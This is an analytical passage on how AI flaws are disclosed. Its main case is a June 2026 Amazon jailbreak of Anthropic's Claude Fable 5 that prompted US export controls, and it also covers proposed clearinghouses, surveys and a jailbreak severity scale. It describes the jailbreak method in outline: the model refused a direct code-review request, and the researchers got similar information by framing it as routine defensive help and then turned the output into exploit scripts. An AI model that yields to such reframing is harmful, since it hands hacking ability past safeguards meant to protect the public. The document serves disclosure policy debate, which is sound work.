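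FLARE-AI was still at an early stage when it opened. Reports went only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, according to the launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The system makes it easier to send a report, but it cannot make a company read the report or change a confidentiality agreement that a researcher has already signed.

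### A defense sponsor as recipient

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would notify "relevant government entities" at the same time as the developers, but they do not specify whether these would include defense agencies. An agency whose forces use the affected model has a legitimate reason to want early reports, because it could stop using the model, add a filter, or help test the repair.

The same report would give the agency a working attack before other users had any protection. During a 90-day embargo, the agency could use the attack against anyone who ran the model. Researchers and foreign companies might then avoid the clearinghouse, especially if they could not see who had read their reports. Wang and colleagues warned the Chinese developer DeepSeek along with three American companies, and the agency, as a US sponsor, might not want its grantees to do the same.

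Keeping defense agencies out entirely would be difficult because CERT/CC belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department sponsors. It matters more who may open a report and for what purpose. A sponsor could receive an early notice giving the affected product, the severity and the planned publication date, but not the working prompts. If its forces used that product, it could also receive the same protective information as other large customers. A civilian body could keep the prompts.

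Bounty programs pose a separate problem for defense-funded universities. A researcher who signs a lasting confidentiality agreement may no longer be free to publish the results, and the results could then lose the export-control exclusion for fundamental research. A temporary embargo would avoid much of this problem. Universities should read a company's bounty terms as carefully as those of a DARPA grant.

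### What researchers think

The best-known surveys on these questions are several years old. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They received 524 responses, a 17% response rate, and published the results in 2021. Among respondents, 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. Those who agreed were about 10% of everyone invited, and nonrespondents' views are unknown. The question did not cover whether a military sponsor should have a veto.

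Respondents generally had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, but their opposition to military research depended on the kind of work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Research on attacking AI could fall anywhere between these, depending on whether the sponsor wanted to protect its own systems or disable someone else's.

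In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a smaller survey of 160 AI professionals in US industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose. Their answers may not reflect the views of university researchers, whose careers depend more on publication.

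Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the jailbreaks that followed it. Longpre and colleagues consulted experts in 2026 about the design of a reporting tool, but did not poll the field. A useful new survey would include separate questions about a short delay, a copy sent to the sponsor, and a sponsor's right to refuse publication, because a researcher could easily accept the first and reject the last.

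## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026 an unpublished report on a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on a commercial AI model for the first time. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

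Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked much of this ability. Officials feared that a jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

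### How the report reached the government

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, as coordinated disclosure requires. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a June 11 phone call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while discussing something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), so the government may have had more than one report to consider.

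Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company got. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, and mentioned only a "national security threat". An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline that night.

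Anthropic had at most three days to respond to Amazon's report before the government acted. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it probably did not want to damage the company, but it could still have misjudged the danger.

The speed of the response also depended on who made the report. Barton-Cooper had reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to SpaceXAI and received only an automatic reply, while Amazon's chief executive reached a cabinet member within hours about a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor.

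### What the paper contained

Amazon's paper was not public on June 15, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026), and Amazon does not appear to have published it since. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the bounty-program specialist Anthropic asked to review it. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her.

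According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got similar information by asking for routine defensive help, and turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software. She agreed that the researchers were trying to get past Fable's safeguards, but thought the model had done what defenders need it to do.

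Her description of the paper is the best outside evidence available. Her view of the order is easier to dispute, because she has long opposed broad export controls on security work and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. Anthropic also chose her as the reviewer. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but that remark does not address anything she wrote about the paper.

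On June 12, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns had already told Axios that the model's ability to write such code was the main issue. Security teams write this kind of code to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers can adapt it.

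### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no additional capability on these examples.

The result is weaker evidence about harder problems. Known flaws may appear in a model's training data, and planted ones may be easy to spot. A weaker model could therefore match Fable 5 on such code even if the same technique would let Fable 5 find flaws elsewhere that no weaker model could. Someone would have to try the technique on difficult, unfamiliar code to find out. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the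 whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. He added that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

Anthropic was also judging its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. It reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would be a notable concession from the department that had issued the order, but it comes from Anthropic's summary. It also concerns the safeguards in general, which could be strong even if Amazon had found a serious gap.

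Anthropic had never claimed that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Anthropic's own documentation described a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no one had found a universal jailbreak.

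### The government's case and the open letter

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. We Got This Covered, drawing on Politico, reported that a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. The official called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

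Comparing Fable with weaker models does not fully resolve this concern. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the standard set by Mythos. On that view, a gap in Fable's safeguards is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model because it may expose more dangerous abilities. But the government has not publicly shown that Amazon's technique exposed those abilities.

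Anthropic's reaction also angered officials. One source told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company's first position was that the jailbreak was not a real issue and that Anthropic would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while another source close to the company had said only that the government did not object.

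The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, though a White House official said that dispute was unrelated.

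On June 14 Stamos and other security specialists asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. The letter had over 100 signatories when SC Media covered it, and nearly 150 by June 16. They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that secure code review should not count as an offensive ability. The letter shows that many experienced defenders thought the order would hurt their work. It does not independently confirm the paper's contents, because Moussouris wrote that the other signatories had not read the paper.

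### Export law and a deployed model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on two provisions. The first concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Gizmodo pointed out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

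According to the essay, using a model probably does not count as exporting it, even under the deemed-export rule. A Fable user sends prompts and receives answers but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab might collect enough answers to train a model with similar abilities, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing. But the same rule exempts object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

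Lawfare was more sympathetic. Before the letter became public, it wrote that the order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its technical evidence, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. Another company sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

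The order restricted the models but not Amazon's paper. If Amazon had posted the paper openly, the export exclusion for published research would probably have covered it. Commerce could therefore have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 while anyone in the world could still read how to get around its safeguards.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them will reach only low-risk work. It calls this a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique entered this margin without unlocking anything dangerous.

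The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon's red team helped improve the safeguards, according to *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by the security chief of Amazon's cloud business. The fix took less than three weeks, while software vendors often get 90 days to fix a flaw. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and attackers who adapt to the new classifier could succeed more often.

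The restrictions also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without saying how many more. Moussouris, who had predicted the problem, objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos and must use the restricted model. Attackers, meanwhile, can turn to foreign or open-weight models.

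If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, the repair made that work harder and prevented little harm. If the government was right about the danger, the inconvenience may have been worthwhile. Either way, Anthropic had a strong reason to make the repair because its products were offline.

Commerce let some trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on June 26, as Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Commerce's letter did not define what would count as a breach or give Anthropic a right to appeal.

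### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began drafting a shared method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft, which covers only jailbreaks related to hacking and scores them on four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers significantly speed up the work of experts | Widely available tools can already do the same |
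| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The four scores together give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

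If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then could have been serious, but one that helps someone find it today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects it. If Anthropic's account of its tests is right, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably also be rated CJS-0. That rating would depend heavily on a comparison that Anthropic ran on its own product.

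Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score on this scale, because a public technique gets the full score for discoverability and a confidential one can get zero. That makes sense for a company deciding how quickly to respond. But the scale would be a poor test of whether researchers should publish, because it doesn't measure the benefits of warning other developers or letting outsiders check a claim.

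CNAS proposes similar criteria but would have CAISI and the NSA run the assessment. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and authorize public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. The developer would no longer make the comparison itself. But the NSA, which might want to use a jailbreak, would get early access to it and a say in whether the public learns of it.

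Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so researchers' reports may not stay with Anthropic.

This will help researchers who have no contacts at the company. It would not have prevented the June dispute, because Amazon had no trouble reaching Anthropic and the dispute was over how serious the finding was.

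### What publication might have changed

Secrecy kept outsiders from checking the claim behind an order that affected hundreds of millions of people. Most of it was probably unnecessary. The code contained only known or planted flaws, so Amazon could have released it and each model's results while withholding the prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. Other researchers could then have tested weaker models on the same code. They would not have needed the jailbreak, because other public models found the flaws without one, according to Anthropic.

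Even full publication might not have settled the argument, because officials may have had evidence from the NSA or the other companies that they could not share. The public evidence for the order is weak, but that does not prove that officials had no good reason for it.

Nobody can know what would have happened if Amazon had posted the paper on June 10. Security researchers might have shown within a day that the technique added little, or attackers might have started using it before Anthropic could respond. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how another person publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 that week, and how Anthropic publicly disputed the claim. A public argument was therefore possible, but it might not have calmed the government. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's claim and a second researcher's claim had both alarmed officials.

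The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, seems to have had considerable influence, although no defense grant is known to have funded Amazon's work. The agency reportedly wanted export controls before the jailbreak existed, then verified the finding that officials used to justify them. An independent body with access to the paper could have checked the NSA's verification without making the method public.
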